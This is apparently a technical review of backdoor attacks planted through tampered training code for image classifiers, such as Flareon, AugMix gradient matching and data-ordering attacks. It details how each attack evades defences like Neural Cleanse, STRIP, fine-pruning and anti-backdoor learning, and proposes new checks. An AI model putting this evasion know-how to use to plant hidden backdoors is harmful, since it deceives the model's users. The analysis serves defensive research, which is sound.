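Matching fails if the ordinary gradients don't vary in the right directions. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, give an example in which every available gradient has the form $(x, 2x)$ and the attacker wants $(1, 1)$. The distance is

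$$\sqrt{(1-x)^2 + (1-2x)^2},$$

which is smallest at $x = 0.6$, where it is 0.447. (The preprint gives 0.5 at $x = 0.5$.) No amount of searching gets any closer.

Their argument that an attacker can match any gradient relies on ordinary gradients varying in every direction, which isn't exactly true of real networks. The gradients of 50,000 training images span at most 50,000 directions, while a network with millions of weights has millions of directions. AugMix adds variety, but with the 20 chains that Rance and colleagues used, it has only 21 adjustable numbers per image, or 2,688 in a batch of 128. The normalised errors they plot lie roughly between 0.4 and 0.8, so the match is partial. An attack can still work if the matching part is what links the trigger to the target class.

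Search is also a matter of cost. Shumailov and colleagues try random batches and keep the best one. If a single random batch is close enough with probability $h$, and the attacker accepts a risk $q$ of finding none, the number of batches to try is

$$n = \frac{\ln q}{\ln(1 - h)}.$$

For a single weight, suppose the target lies two standard deviations from the average gradient and a batch must match it to within a tenth of a standard deviation. Then $h$ is about 0.011, and a 95% chance of success takes about 276 batches. With two independent weights, each under the same conditions, it takes about 26,000. Gradient descent avoids this growth because it computes in every round how to improve all the proportions at once. When Rance and colleagues tried random search with AugMix instead of gradient descent, the error hardly improved.

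### Changing only the order of the data

The AugMix attack builds on an earlier idea by Shumailov and colleagues, who left the images and labels unchanged and interfered only with how the pipeline assembles batches. They describe changing the order of whole batches (reordering), moving examples between batches (reshuffling), and repeating some examples while omitting others (replacement).

Order matters because each step starts from the weights that the previous step left behind. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of batch $j$ at the starting weights and $H_j$ its second derivative, the rate at which that gradient changes. After $N$ steps of size $\eta$, the weights are approximately

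$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta \sum_j g_j + \eta^2 \sum_j \sum_{k<j} H_j\, g_k .$$

Only the last term depends on the order of the batches. For example, suppose one weight starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and two batches have the losses $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$ and $\tfrac{3}{2}(\theta+1)^2$. Training on them in this order gives a weight of $-0.23$, and the reverse order gives $-0.17$. Without the order-dependent term, the result would be $-0.20$, so the order changes the weight by 0.03 in either direction. Halving the step size would make this effect a quarter as large.

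A long run of unhelpful orderings can still lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, reordering complete batches cut accuracy from about 90% to between 75% and 80% when every epoch used the same batches. When the pipeline drew new batches each epoch, as is usual, accuracy fell by no more than 1.64 points. Reshuffling individual examples left image classifiers close to random guessing. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports a milder effect from an attack that placed a short, carefully chosen sequence of examples at the start of training, which reduced accuracy but didn't stop the model from learning.

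None of these results is a backdoor. To plant one, Shumailov and colleagues combined replacement with gradient matching. They sampled 300 batches of ordinary images and trained on the one whose gradient was closest to that of a poisoned batch. They write in the abstract that the attacks change only the order of the data, but that description is too narrow for the backdoor, because the code also chooses which examples the model sees.

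### How strong the two matching attacks are

Both teams trained a model normally on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs and then gave it ten malicious batches. The trigger was a flag-like pattern over the whole image. The table gives the change in clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Attack | Gradients come from | Batch size | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch replacement | The victim's model | 32 | −1.1 | 91.03% ± 12.96 |
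| Batch replacement | The victim's model | 128 | +0.6 | 69.49% ± 20.66 |
| Batch replacement | A surrogate | 32 | +0.6 | 56.31% ± 19.57 |
| Batch replacement | A surrogate | 128 | −0.2 | 68.07% ± 18.55 |
| AugMix | A surrogate | 32 | −4.3 | 84.73% |
| AugMix | A surrogate | 128 | −4.7 | 95.77% |

The figures after "±" are standard deviations across target classes, which Rance and colleagues do not report. They report a relative improvement of 5.2% over the best earlier result. The increase from 91.03% to 95.77% is 4.7 points, well within the variation of the earlier attack.

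AugMix's advantage is much clearer when both attacks use a surrogate, at almost 28 points for a batch size of 128. But part of this advantage may come from the choice of surrogate. Rance and colleagues used a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim's model, a ResNet-50, while Shumailov and colleagues used a ResNet-18 surrogate to attack a VGG16. An attacker who writes the code in advance has to guess the victim's architecture or have the code detect it.

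The attack's success also depends on the trigger. With nine white lines instead of the flag, batch replacement succeeded at most 34% of the time, compared with about 10% for a clean model. Rance and colleagues report AugMix results only for the flag, which is a conspicuous trigger.

These experiments also end with the malicious batches, so neither set of figures shows whether the backdoor would survive further normal training. A real attacker would need either to know when training is about to end or to keep attacking throughout.

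That would take a lot of computation. Each of the 200 search rounds for an AugMix batch needs a forward pass, a backward pass to get the gradient, and a second backward pass through the gradient calculation to work out how to adjust the proportions. An epoch of CIFAR-10 has 391 steps at a batch size of 128, so the 2,000 rounds for ten malicious batches take more computation than five ordinary epochs. Training a surrogate of the same size alongside the victim's model roughly doubles the computation for the rest of the run. Rance and colleagues acknowledge that the search takes a noticeable amount of time.

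### Other random choices in training

Training involves many random choices besides augmentation and batch order. Dropout, for example, switches off a random selection of a network's internal values at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) chose which values to switch off while keeping the usual number. On CIFAR-100 they reduced one class's precision, the share of predictions of that class that are correct, from 81.7% to 47.1% without lowering overall accuracy. The attack sabotages a class but isn't a backdoor, because the errors occur without a trigger. The attacker also has to choose the values carefully. In the same paper, simply dropping the first half of every batch lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by only about 3 points.

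An attacker could also tamper with the random number generator that the augmentation code uses. Dahiya and colleagues, in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), altered a generator's output so that a robustness test gave a false result. This attack did not plant a backdoor either. *One RNG to Rule Them All* lists backdoors among the possible results of compromised randomness in augmentation. However, a random number generator normally has no access to images or labels, and the AugMix attack needs both to compute its gradients.

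Choosing the seed, the number from which a generator derives its sequence, is an even weaker option. Some seeds are easy to predict. For example, Keras, a popular deep learning library, uses a fixed piece of text as the seed by default. An attacker who knows the victim's data and code could simulate training with many seeds and pick the most useful one. But each seed gives only one outcome and takes a full training run to test, whereas the AugMix attack adjusts thousands of numbers in every malicious batch.

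For one simple type of model, chosen randomness is enough to plant a backdoor without touching the data at all. Goldwasser and colleagues describe it in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). The model computes a fixed set of random features and learns only how to weight them:

$$f(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_j w_j \cos\big(2\pi (g_j \cdot x + b_j)\big)\Big).$$

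Honest code draws each list of numbers $g_j$ from a normal distribution. The malicious code uses the same training algorithm but draws lists that only look normally distributed. For a secret vector $k$, every product $g_j \cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input therefore shifts each cosine by half a cycle, so a feature of 0.81 becomes $-0.81$. All the features change sign, and so does the answer.

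Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the two kinds of lists, even with full access to the model. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with two ordinary numerical libraries, and their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models. Another efficient test might still find one, and Collins and colleagues didn't try to reproduce the cryptographic argument. The construction also relies on features that stay fixed during training, whereas a deep network adjusts its features at every step.

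### What each attack changes

The table covers the attacks that plant a backdoor. "Label" means the label the model trains on, since none of these attacks alters the labels on disk.

| Attack | Label | Image content | Role of the correct label | Random choices | Added computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple transform | Changed to the target class | Transformed, usually the same class | None | Honest | Almost none |
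| Generated image | Unchanged, but false for the new picture | Replaced by a triggered image of another class | None, because the generator recognises the class from the picture | Honest | None beyond an honest generator |
| AugMix | Unchanged and correct | Ordinary augmentation | Needed to compute gradients | Blending proportions selected | A surrogate and 200 search rounds per malicious batch |
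| Batch replacement | Unchanged and correct | Unchanged | Needed to compute gradients | Examples in each batch selected | 300 candidate batches per malicious batch, and usually a surrogate |
| Random features | Unchanged and correct | Unchanged | None | Features drawn from a secret distribution | Little |
| Flareon, fixed fields | Unchanged and correct | Slightly distorted, same class | Determines the distortion | Honest | Almost none |
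| Blind attack | Changed on triggered copies | Trigger added to copies | Can determine the false label | Honest | Up to one forward and two backward passes per attacked step |

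## Why checks of labels and loss functions miss these attacks

Qin and colleagues argue that Flareon escapes routine inspection because the labels are correct, the loss code is unchanged, the altered images look like ordinary augmented ones, the added computation is small and the trained model does well on ordinary images. This argument assumes that the inspector checks each of these separately. The problem in Flareon is the relation between labels and images, because each image's label determines how it is distorted.

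### The same loss function with a different objective

Flareon leaves the loss function unchanged but changes the images that the pipeline produces. The training objective is the average loss over all those images, so it changes too and can have a different best solution. Qin and colleagues write in their abstract that Flareon does not modify "the training loss objective", which is true only of the loss function.

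Suppose some training pictures are so blurred that nobody can tell whether they show a cat or a dog, and half of them show each. With honest augmentation, the best a model can do is give each class a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. If Flareon distorts 80% of these pictures, the displacement field identifies the class and the loss on them can fall to zero. The lowest possible average is then

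$$0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.69 = 0.14.$$

A model that ignores the fields can't get its loss below 0.69, so for these pictures the objective directly rewards learning the fields. A line-by-line comparison of the loss code would still show no difference.

Honest augmentation changes the objective too, so a reviewer learns more by asking whether the label affects which image the loss function receives.

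### Looking at the images

Displaying a batch is a good way to catch attacks that produce false labels. In the generator attack by Rance and colleagues, some triggered zeros are labeled "1". If the generator turns half of the ones in MNIST into such zeros, about 5.6% of all training images are visibly mislabeled, and someone who displays 64 images has a 97% chance of seeing at least one. Rance and colleagues expect few users to look, since the images usually go straight to the model.

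Displaying what the data loader returns does not reveal the blind attack of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, because that attack makes its triggered copies later, inside the loss function.

With Flareon there is no single wrong image to find. The changes also largely cancel out in an average across a class, but a small calculation avoids the cancellation. Take the same pixel in four dog pictures, and suppose its right-hand neighbour is brighter by 40, −40, 10 and −10. If the dog field reads this pixel from 0.3 pixels further right, its brightness changes by 12, −12, 3 and −3, which averages zero. Multiplying each change by its slope before adding gives

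$$\frac{12 \cdot 40 + 12 \cdot 40 + 3 \cdot 10 + 3 \cdot 10}{40^2 + 40^2 + 10^2 + 10^2} = \frac{1020}{3400} = 0.3,$$

which is the displacement. Honest code that draws a new random distortion for every image would give a result near zero over many images. The method needs each image from just before and just after the distortion, however, and a user who saves both probably already suspects something.

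### Noticing the loss of accuracy

Flareon lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.79 points, from about 96%. Whether a victim can detect this drop depends partly on the number of test images. If a model classifies a share $p$ of $n$ test images correctly, the standard error of that share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If we treat the results of two models as independent, the squared standard error of their difference is the sum of their squared standard errors.

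With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.29 points. The drop is nearly three times that, so it is unlikely to be due to the chance selection of test images. With 1,000 test images, the standard error is 0.90 points, which is too large to detect the drop reliably. Differences between training runs add uncertainty, and most victims have no clean model for comparison. The AugMix and generator attacks are easier to notice this way because they reduce accuracy much more.

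### Reading and testing the loss code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe manual review as the only defence in use against malicious code in open-source machine learning frameworks. They found that the tests for three popular PyTorch libraries, fairseq, Transformers and fast.ai, check the shape of the loss but not its value. The blind attack passes these tests because it returns a single number, like any other loss function.

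A stricter test would pass known scores and a label to the loss function and check the loss it returns. For example, the scores 2, 1 and 0 with the first class as the label should give 0.41. Results on graphics cards vary slightly from run to run, so the test has to allow a small margin. The test would catch the blind attack only if the malicious code were active during the test. It can't catch Flareon, because the loss function correctly computes the loss on the distorted image.

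### Profiling a training step

Fixed fields add very little computation. To distort a small colour image, the code averages four neighbours for each of 3,072 colour values, which takes about 12,000 multiplications plus some work to find the positions. A ResNet-18 adapted to images of this size needs roughly half a billion multiplications for one forward pass. The distortion therefore adds too little to the total running time to be noticed. Many pipelines also augment the next batch in separate processes while the graphics card trains on the current one, so the extra work may not lengthen a step.

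A profiler lists operations by name as well as by duration, and the names are a better clue. A pipeline that only flips and crops images does not need a function that samples between pixels, so finding one in the profile is a reason to investigate. The name does not help when the pipeline also rotates or shears images, since those changes can use the same function. A profiler that records only the main process may miss the augmentation altogether.

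Profiling is more useful against the AugMix attack, whose 200 search rounds per malicious batch are hard to hide.

### Comparing computational graphs

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a defence against their own blind attack. Training software computes gradients using a computational graph, which records the operations that lead from a model's input to its loss, such as convolutions and additions, and how they connect. The attack needs an extra forward pass for each extra loss, and each pass adds operations to the graph.

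In one proposed defense, an expert builds the computational graph for the honest code, checks it and signs it, and the developers publish it with the model's code. During training, a program checks at every step that the current graph exactly matches the published one, because an attack can succeed even if it is active in only some steps. Counting the loss functions in the graph isn't enough, since malicious code can compute a loss without calling the standard function.

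The defence assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code and can't alter the published graph. Flareon breaks the first assumption by applying its fixed fields to the image before the model receives it. The software normally records only operations it will need gradients through, so the graph from the loss back to the weights is the same with and without the attack. The AugMix attack should also pass, because it runs its search on a separate surrogate model and gives the victim's model a normal batch.

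Flareon's code has to compute gradients for learned fields, however, so the sampling operation is part of the graph while the fields are changing. They change only in the first sixtieth of the training steps, but a comparison at every step would include those steps. These conclusions follow from how the attacks work. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a prototype of the comparison and used it on the blind attack two years before Flareon appeared.

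Exact matching can also raise false alarms. Some training methods randomly skip whole layers, which changes the graph from one step to the next.

### Watching how quickly examples are learned

Another check tracks the loss of each training example. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks. In every case, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned examples than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs.

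Simply deleting the examples with the lowest loss doesn't work well, because some poisoned examples keep a high loss and some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 examples. Later in training, many clean examples have a low loss too. Anti-backdoor learning therefore first widens the gap. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, it replaces the loss $\ell$ of each example with

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\,\ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5.$$

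Training lowers a loss of 0.9 as usual, but a loss of 0.3 counts as −0.3, so minimizing that number raises the loss. The loss on clean examples therefore stays near 0.5, while the loss on poisoned examples tends to fall below that anyway because the model learns them so quickly. The method then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. For the remaining 80 epochs, it raises the loss on these 500 and lowers it on all other examples, so that the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class.

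With the defence, the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.73% to 7.69%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. The defence worked even when the poisoned images had correct labels, cutting the success rates of two clean-label attacks from above 99% to 0.09% and 0%.

All these attacks left most of the data clean, but Flareon distorts 80% of each batch. Li and colleagues also tested attacks that poisoned larger shares of the data, while still isolating only 1% of the examples. The table gives the attack success rate after the defence. Without the defence, the rate was 100% for all four attacks when they poisoned 10% of the data.

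| Share poisoned | BadNets (a patch) | Trojan (a pattern derived from a trained model) | Blend (a second image mixed in) | Dynamic (a different pattern for each image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.04% | 3.81% | 16.23% | 18.46% |
| 50% | 4.98% | 16.11% | 27.28% | 25.74% |
| 70% | 5.02% | 29.29% | 62.28% | 69.36% |

Li and colleagues write that the method fails at 70%, although it still works against BadNets. They add that nobody should train on such a dataset. A victim of Flareon can't follow this advice, because the stored dataset is clean.

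The BadNets column shows that a large share of poisoned examples doesn't by itself defeat anti-backdoor learning. Flareon causes two further problems. The method isolates stored images, but Flareon's code selects different images to distort in every batch, so no fixed set of poisoned images exists. When the method later raises the loss on the 500 images it isolated, the augmentation code distorts most of them again. The model then unlearns a dog picture's content along with the dog field, while it continues to learn both from the other 49,500 images.

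The method also relies on a single target class. Flareon has a field for every class, and the 500 images with the lowest loss may come mostly from a few easy classes, which would leave the other fields intact. Li and colleagues did not test this kind of attack, so it is unknown how much the method would weaken Flareon.

*FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) points out that some backdoors are no easier to learn than ordinary features. But Flareon's fields follow a simple rule, so the speed at which a model learns them may still give some sign of the backdoor.

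One test is to pass held-out images and their labels through the training augmentation code, then measure the model's accuracy on the augmented images. Ordinary augmentation makes images harder to classify, so accuracy should fall. Under Flareon it should rise, because the distortion fields indicate the correct class. If 80% of the images were distorted and the model classified all of those and 95% of the rest correctly, its accuracy would be $0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 95 = 99\%$, or a little less because the other augmentations make the images harder to classify. If the user supplied wrong labels instead, the fields would indicate the wrong classes, and accuracy measured against the correct labels should fall to roughly 20%. These figures are predictions based on Flareon's published success rates, not measurements.

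### Swapping the labels

A user can also test for label dependence without training a model. The user runs the augmentation code on a batch, resets the random seed, gives every image a different label and runs the code again. Code that ignores labels makes the same random choices both times and returns identical images, while code that uses the label to choose a distortion returns different ones. This test is deduced from how Flareon works, and an experiment is still needed to show whether it is useful in practice.

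In an example with two cat pictures and two dog pictures, the cat field at one pixel points 0.3 pixels to the right and the dog field points 0.2 pixels to the left. The legitimate part of the code adds a random amount to the brightness of each whole picture, and with the chosen seed these amounts are 5, −10, 20 and 0. The user then relabels every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat.

| Picture | Left neighbour, pixel, right neighbour | Honest code, either label | Tampered code, true label | Tampered code, swapped label |
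|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 80, 100, 140 | 105 | 117 | 101 |
| Cat 2 | 60, 50, 20 | 40 | 31 | 42 |
| Dog 1 | 200, 180, 190 | 200 | 204 | 203 |
| Dog 2 | 90, 90, 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

For the first cat, the cat field gives $100 + 0.3 \times 40 = 112$, and the dog field gives $100 - 0.2 \times 20 = 96$. Adding 5 gives 117 and 101. A person would hardly notice such differences, but a program finds them by subtracting one result from the other. The last picture doesn't change at this pixel because the area around it is uniform, so the program should compare whole images.

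The user first has to run the code twice with the same seed and the same labels. If the results differ, the seed doesn't control every source of randomness, and the comparison is meaningless. Python, its numerical libraries and each data-loading process can have their own random number generators. Both runs should also start from a fresh copy of the program, because augmentation code can store information between calls, as the AugMix attack does.

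The program should check the returned labels too. Honest mixup and CutMix change labels, but in a predictable way. If the user renames the classes so that cat becomes dog, dog becomes bird and bird becomes cat, a label of "0.6 dog, 0.4 cat" should become "0.6 bird, 0.4 dog", with the same image. A malicious version that always returns class 0 for triggered images fails this check. The test would give these results for the attacks discussed so far:

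| Attack | Images differ | Returned labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flareon | Yes | No |
| AugMix | Yes | No |
| Simple transform with a changed label | No | Yes |
| Generated image | No | No |
| Blind attack | No | No |

The generator passes because it identifies the class from the picture and never receives the label. The blind attack passes because its code is outside the augmentation step.

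Code without a backdoor can also fail a test of whether the augmented images depend on the labels. A pipeline for handwritten digits might flip an 8 but not a 2, and one for classifying diseases might alter images of rare diseases more often. Adversarial training, which changes images to increase the model's error, uses the label to compute the change. When a pipeline fails the test, someone therefore has to explain why its images depend on the labels.

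### Withholding the labels

A stronger remedy is to give the augmentation code only the images and attach the labels afterwards. Information theory shows what this prevents. The mutual information $I(Y; X)$ measures, in bits, how much an image $X$ reveals about its label $Y$. If the code computes a new image $X'$ from $X$ and from random numbers that are unrelated to the label, the data-processing inequality guarantees that

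$$I(Y; X') \le I(Y; X).$$

Code without access to labels can lose information about the label but can't add any. In the example of the blurred animals, the two classes are equally likely and the pictures contain no information about the label, so $I(Y; X) = 0$. Such code leaves the lowest possible loss on these pictures at 0.69. Flareon distorts 80% of the pictures with a field that identifies the class, which adds one bit per distorted picture, so $I(Y; X')$ rises to 0.8 bits.

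The guarantee applies only if the augmentation code cannot get the labels another way. File and folder names often contain the class. If the stored images are sorted by class, an image's position in the dataset also reveals its label. Packages in the same Python program can read each other's memory, so the augmentation code would have to run in a separate process that receives only pixel values.

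Most training pictures aren't ambiguous, however, and for them the inequality rules out very little. A clear photograph of a dog already contains nearly all the information about its label. The inequality limits how much information the altered image contains but not how easily a model can read it. An attacker's code could estimate the class from the picture and choose the field accordingly. With ten equally common classes, a label is worth $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. If the estimate is correct with probability $q$ and its errors are spread evenly, the field still reveals

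$$\log_2 10 + q \log_2 q + (1-q) \log_2 \frac{1-q}{9} \text{ bits.}$$

This is 2.88 bits for $q = 0.95$ and 1.97 bits for $q = 0.80$. The field would no longer predict the label perfectly, but Hermann and colleagues found that networks can favour an easily read feature over a more reliable one. Rance and colleagues showed that malicious augmentation can recognise a class without receiving a label, though their generator badly damaged clean accuracy in their experiments.

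Withholding labels still makes the attack much harder. Fixed fields take a few lines of code and work with any set of classes. A classifier inside the augmentation code needs weights and adds computation that a profiler may show, and the attacker must know the victim's classes in advance.

Mixup and CutMix would have to change, but their augmentation code could work without access to the labels. It could return the blended image, the two source images' positions in the batch and the blending proportion. Trusted code could then compute the blended label and check that the image matches those sources and that proportion. Class-specific augmentation and adversarial training do require labels, so users of these methods have to rely on tests and code review.

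Malicious code could also start attacking only after it has processed thousands of batches, just as the blind attack on ImageNet started only after the loss had fallen. A label-swapping test on the first batch would miss such an attack. The user can repeat the test at random points in the real training run by copying the augmentation process in its current state and giving the copy the same images with swapped labels. If the code attacks one batch in ten, 29 such tests have a 95% chance of including at least one attacked batch. Each test requires augmenting one extra batch but no extra pass through the model.

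## Finding or removing a backdoor in the trained model

A victim of tampered training code still has the finished model and usually some images that it wasn't trained on, which is all that many defences need. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, and nearly 60% of the methods work on finished models. Nobody can try every possible change to an image, so each method assumes something about how a backdoor behaves. Flareon's displacement fields don't fit most of these assumptions.

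### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, assumes that one small pattern is enough to send images of any class to the target class. In a clean model, it takes a large change to turn every kind of picture into a "dog". In a model with a patch backdoor, the patch is enough. For each class $t$, the method searches for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that minimise

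$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big((1-m)\odot x + m \odot p,\; t\big)\big] + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 .$$

The mask sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The first term is small when the model assigns the altered images to class $t$. The second term grows with the size of the mask, $\lVert m \rVert_1$, weighted by $\lambda$.

The search always finds a mask, even in a clean model, so the method looks for a class whose mask is unusually small. Each class's anomaly score is the distance of its mask size from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. The constant makes the divisor match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. A small mask with a score above 2 suggests a backdoor.

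Here are two invented sets of mask sizes for ten classes:

| Backdoor | Mask sizes | Median | Median distance | Score of the smallest mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target class | 60, 62, 58, 65, 61, 59, 63, 57, 64, 20 | 60.5 | 2.5 | $40.5 / 3.71 = 10.9$ |
| A trigger for every class | 20, 22, 18, 25, 21, 19, 23, 17, 24, 20 | 20.5 | 2.0 | $3.5 / 2.97 = 1.2$ |

In the second row every class has a small trigger, so none of them stands out, and the method declares the model clean.

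Qin and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse did not detect Flareon's fixed displacement fields. One likely reason is the lack of an outlier. Another is that Neural Cleanse searches by pasting the same pattern on every picture, whereas the change a displacement field makes depends on the picture.

Learned fields gave higher anomaly scores, though the test doesn't establish why. Training adjusts these fields along the model's gradients, and Neural Cleanse also follows gradients, so it may find a good imitation of them more easily. Training may also find a much more efficient field for some classes than for others, which would create outliers. Learned fields let the attacker achieve the same attack success rate with less visible distortion, but they make the finished model look more suspicious.

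A defender who suspects this kind of attack could search for a small displacement field that sends most images to class $t$, instead of a mask and a pattern. This is feasible because gradients can pass through the sampling function, which is also how Flareon's learned variant works. The defender would then have to compare the sizes of these fields with those from a model known to be clean, since comparing classes with each other fails when all of them have a trigger. This proposal would need testing on real models.

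### Blending images and pruning neurons

STRIP, by Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), checks inputs rather than the model. It blends each incoming image with several clean ones, one at a time, and assumes that a trigger survives the blending. If a clean image of a cat is blended separately with a truck, a ship and a bird, the predictions should be uncertain and varied, but if the cat image carries a trigger patch for "dog", it should be classified as "dog" every time.

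STRIP measures the model's uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives one of ten classes a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest evenly, the entropy is 0.11 bits. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1.49 bits. STRIP averages the entropy over the blends and rejects inputs with a very low average.

Qin and colleagues found that images with Flareon's triggers had entropies similar to those of clean images, so the method could not separate the two. This is probably because a field marks an image by changing the differences between neighbouring pixels, and blending in another picture obscures those changes. Suppose two neighbouring pixels differ by 40, and the field reduces the difference to 8. If the same two pixels differ by 30 in the other picture, an equal blend has a difference of 19 with the field and 35 without it. Both are ordinary values, and the model has no way to separate the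 two pictures' contributions. A bright patch, by contrast, remains visible after blending, though paler.

Fine-pruning (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) relies on the backdoor having its own neurons, which are inactive on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the model, removes the least active neurons in a late layer and trains the rest a little further. Qin and colleagues found that Flareon's backdoor survived the pruning. Flareon's fields alter the contrast between neighbouring pixels, and filters that respond to this contrast are active on almost any photograph. If the model detects the fields with such filters, removing inactive neurons leaves the backdoor in place, and the defender can't remove the active ones without making the model less accurate on clean images.

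### Heat maps

Grad-CAM is a general tool for showing which parts of an image a prediction depends on. It takes the output $A^k$ of each channel in a late convolutional layer, weights it by the average gradient $\alpha_k$ of the class score with respect to that channel, and keeps the positive part of the sum:

$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

Using saliency maps to detect a backdoor assumes that the trigger draws the model's attention to one place. If the model classifies an image as a speed limit sign and the map is bright only over a yellow sticker, that suggests a backdoor. A displacement field used as a trigger covers the whole image, and the maps that Qin and colleagues produced did not reveal a suspicious region.

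The test is weak for small images. In a ResNet-18 adapted to CIFAR-10, the last convolutional layer has a grid of 4 by 4 positions, so each cell of the map covers 64 pixels of the image. The test also requires a triggered image, which a defender doesn't have before an attack.

### Repairing the model with clean images

A defender may skip detection and try to repair the model with a small set of clean images. Three well-known methods do this in different ways:

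- **Neural attention distillation** (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) first trains a copy of the model further on clean images. It then trains the original model to have the same internal attention maps as the copy, on the assumption that the further training has already weakened the backdoor in the copy.
- **Adversarial neuron pruning** (Wu and Wang, 2021) disturbs the weights of neurons in the direction that most increases the error on clean images. It assumes that the neurons behind a backdoor are the most sensitive to this, and removes them.
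- **I-BAU** (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) searches for a single change that raises the loss on many clean images at once, then trains the model to classify the changed images correctly. It alternates between the two steps. The assumption is that the search will find something close to the trigger.

Flareon's design suggests difficulties for at least two of them. One is further training on clean images. In the model with two weights, $w_c$ for the picture's content and $w_f$ for the field, a clean image carries no field, so its loss doesn't depend on $w_f$ and the gradient for $w_f$ is zero. Only $w_c$ changes, however long the defender trains. In a real network the two abilities share weights, so clean training will disturb the backdoor to some extent, but the clean images don't specifically counteract it. Another is I-BAU, which, like Neural Cleanse, would have to imitate a displacement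 field with one fixed pattern for all pictures. Unlike Neural Cleanse, though, it doesn't need one class to stand out.

Someone who repairs the model will probably use the existing training pipeline. If that pipeline still contains the tampered augmentation code, the code will distort most of the clean images according to their labels, and the model will learn the backdoor again.

### Backdoors with several target classes

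More recent defences don't necessarily do better when a backdoor has several targets. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, tested six of these defences on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They put the same trigger, a white square of 3 by 3 pixels, on 5% of the stored training images and changed each label to a target determined by the image's original class. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence, averaged over five runs.

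| Defence | What it assumes | 1 target | 2 targets | 5 targets | 10 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97.4% | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | The model learns triggered images sooner | 2.0% | 86.0% | 78.4% | 79.0% |
| The Victim and the Beneficiary | The same | 0.7% | 4.6% | 58.9% | 85.4% |
| IBD-PSC | Triggered predictions survive stronger internal signals | 0.6% | 5.9% | 43.0% | 72.5% |
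| SCALE-UP | Triggered predictions survive multiplied pixel values | 12.1% | 46.6% | 53.9% | 73.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | One class has an unusually small trigger | 6.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Fine-pruning | The backdoor has its own neurons | 1.3% | 79.3% | 71.5% | 5.8% |

All six defences work against a backdoor with a single target class, and most fail against one with ten. In the extended version of the paper (2025), measurements support the explanation that the defences' assumptions stop holding when there are more targets. With one target, the mask that Neural Cleanse found for the target class was clearly the smallest, but with more targets all the masks were similar in size. The loss on triggered images fell quickly only with one target. With ten, it was higher than the loss on clean images, so a method that isolates the examples with the lowest loss would pick the wrong ones.

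With ten targets, fine-pruning cut the attack success rate to 5.8%. This doesn't fit the extended version's explanation that pruning fails with several targets because the model must first recognise the original class, and uses the same neurons for this as for clean images. With lower shares of altered images, between 0.2% and 0.6%, the attack success rate after pruning was between 23% and 45%. Results varied widely between runs in many of these settings, so pruning seems erratic here rather than useless.

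Flareon has a target for every class, but that doesn't make it safe from these defences, because its backdoor has a different structure from those in these experiments. There, the model has to recognise the picture before it can respond to the square, whereas each of Flareon's fields leads to the same class on every picture. The extended version tests an attack with Flareon's structure, One-to-N by Xue and colleagues (2020), in which patches of different intensity lead to different classes. IBD-PSC kept the attack's success rate below 40% with two, five, eight and ten targets. Wang, Tian and colleagues regard such an attack as several single-target attacks combined, with the same weakness that the model reacts too strongly to each trigger.

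By this reasoning, some of the newer methods might work on Flareon. SCALE-UP is an interesting case because of a property of the distortion. Each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones, so multiplying all brightness values by a number $k$ doesn't disturb the field:

$$T_c(kx) = k\,T_c(x).$$

If the field changes a pixel from 100 to 108 and the defender then doubles the values, the pixel becomes 216, which is what the field would have produced on the brighter picture. This holds unless a scaled value exceeds the maximum of 255. If the model's response to the field is as stable under scaling as the field itself, SCALE-UP could pick out triggered images. However, the patches in One-to-N are much cruder triggers, and the images carrying them had false labels, so the comparison justifies testing SCALE-UP on the field but does not show that it would work.

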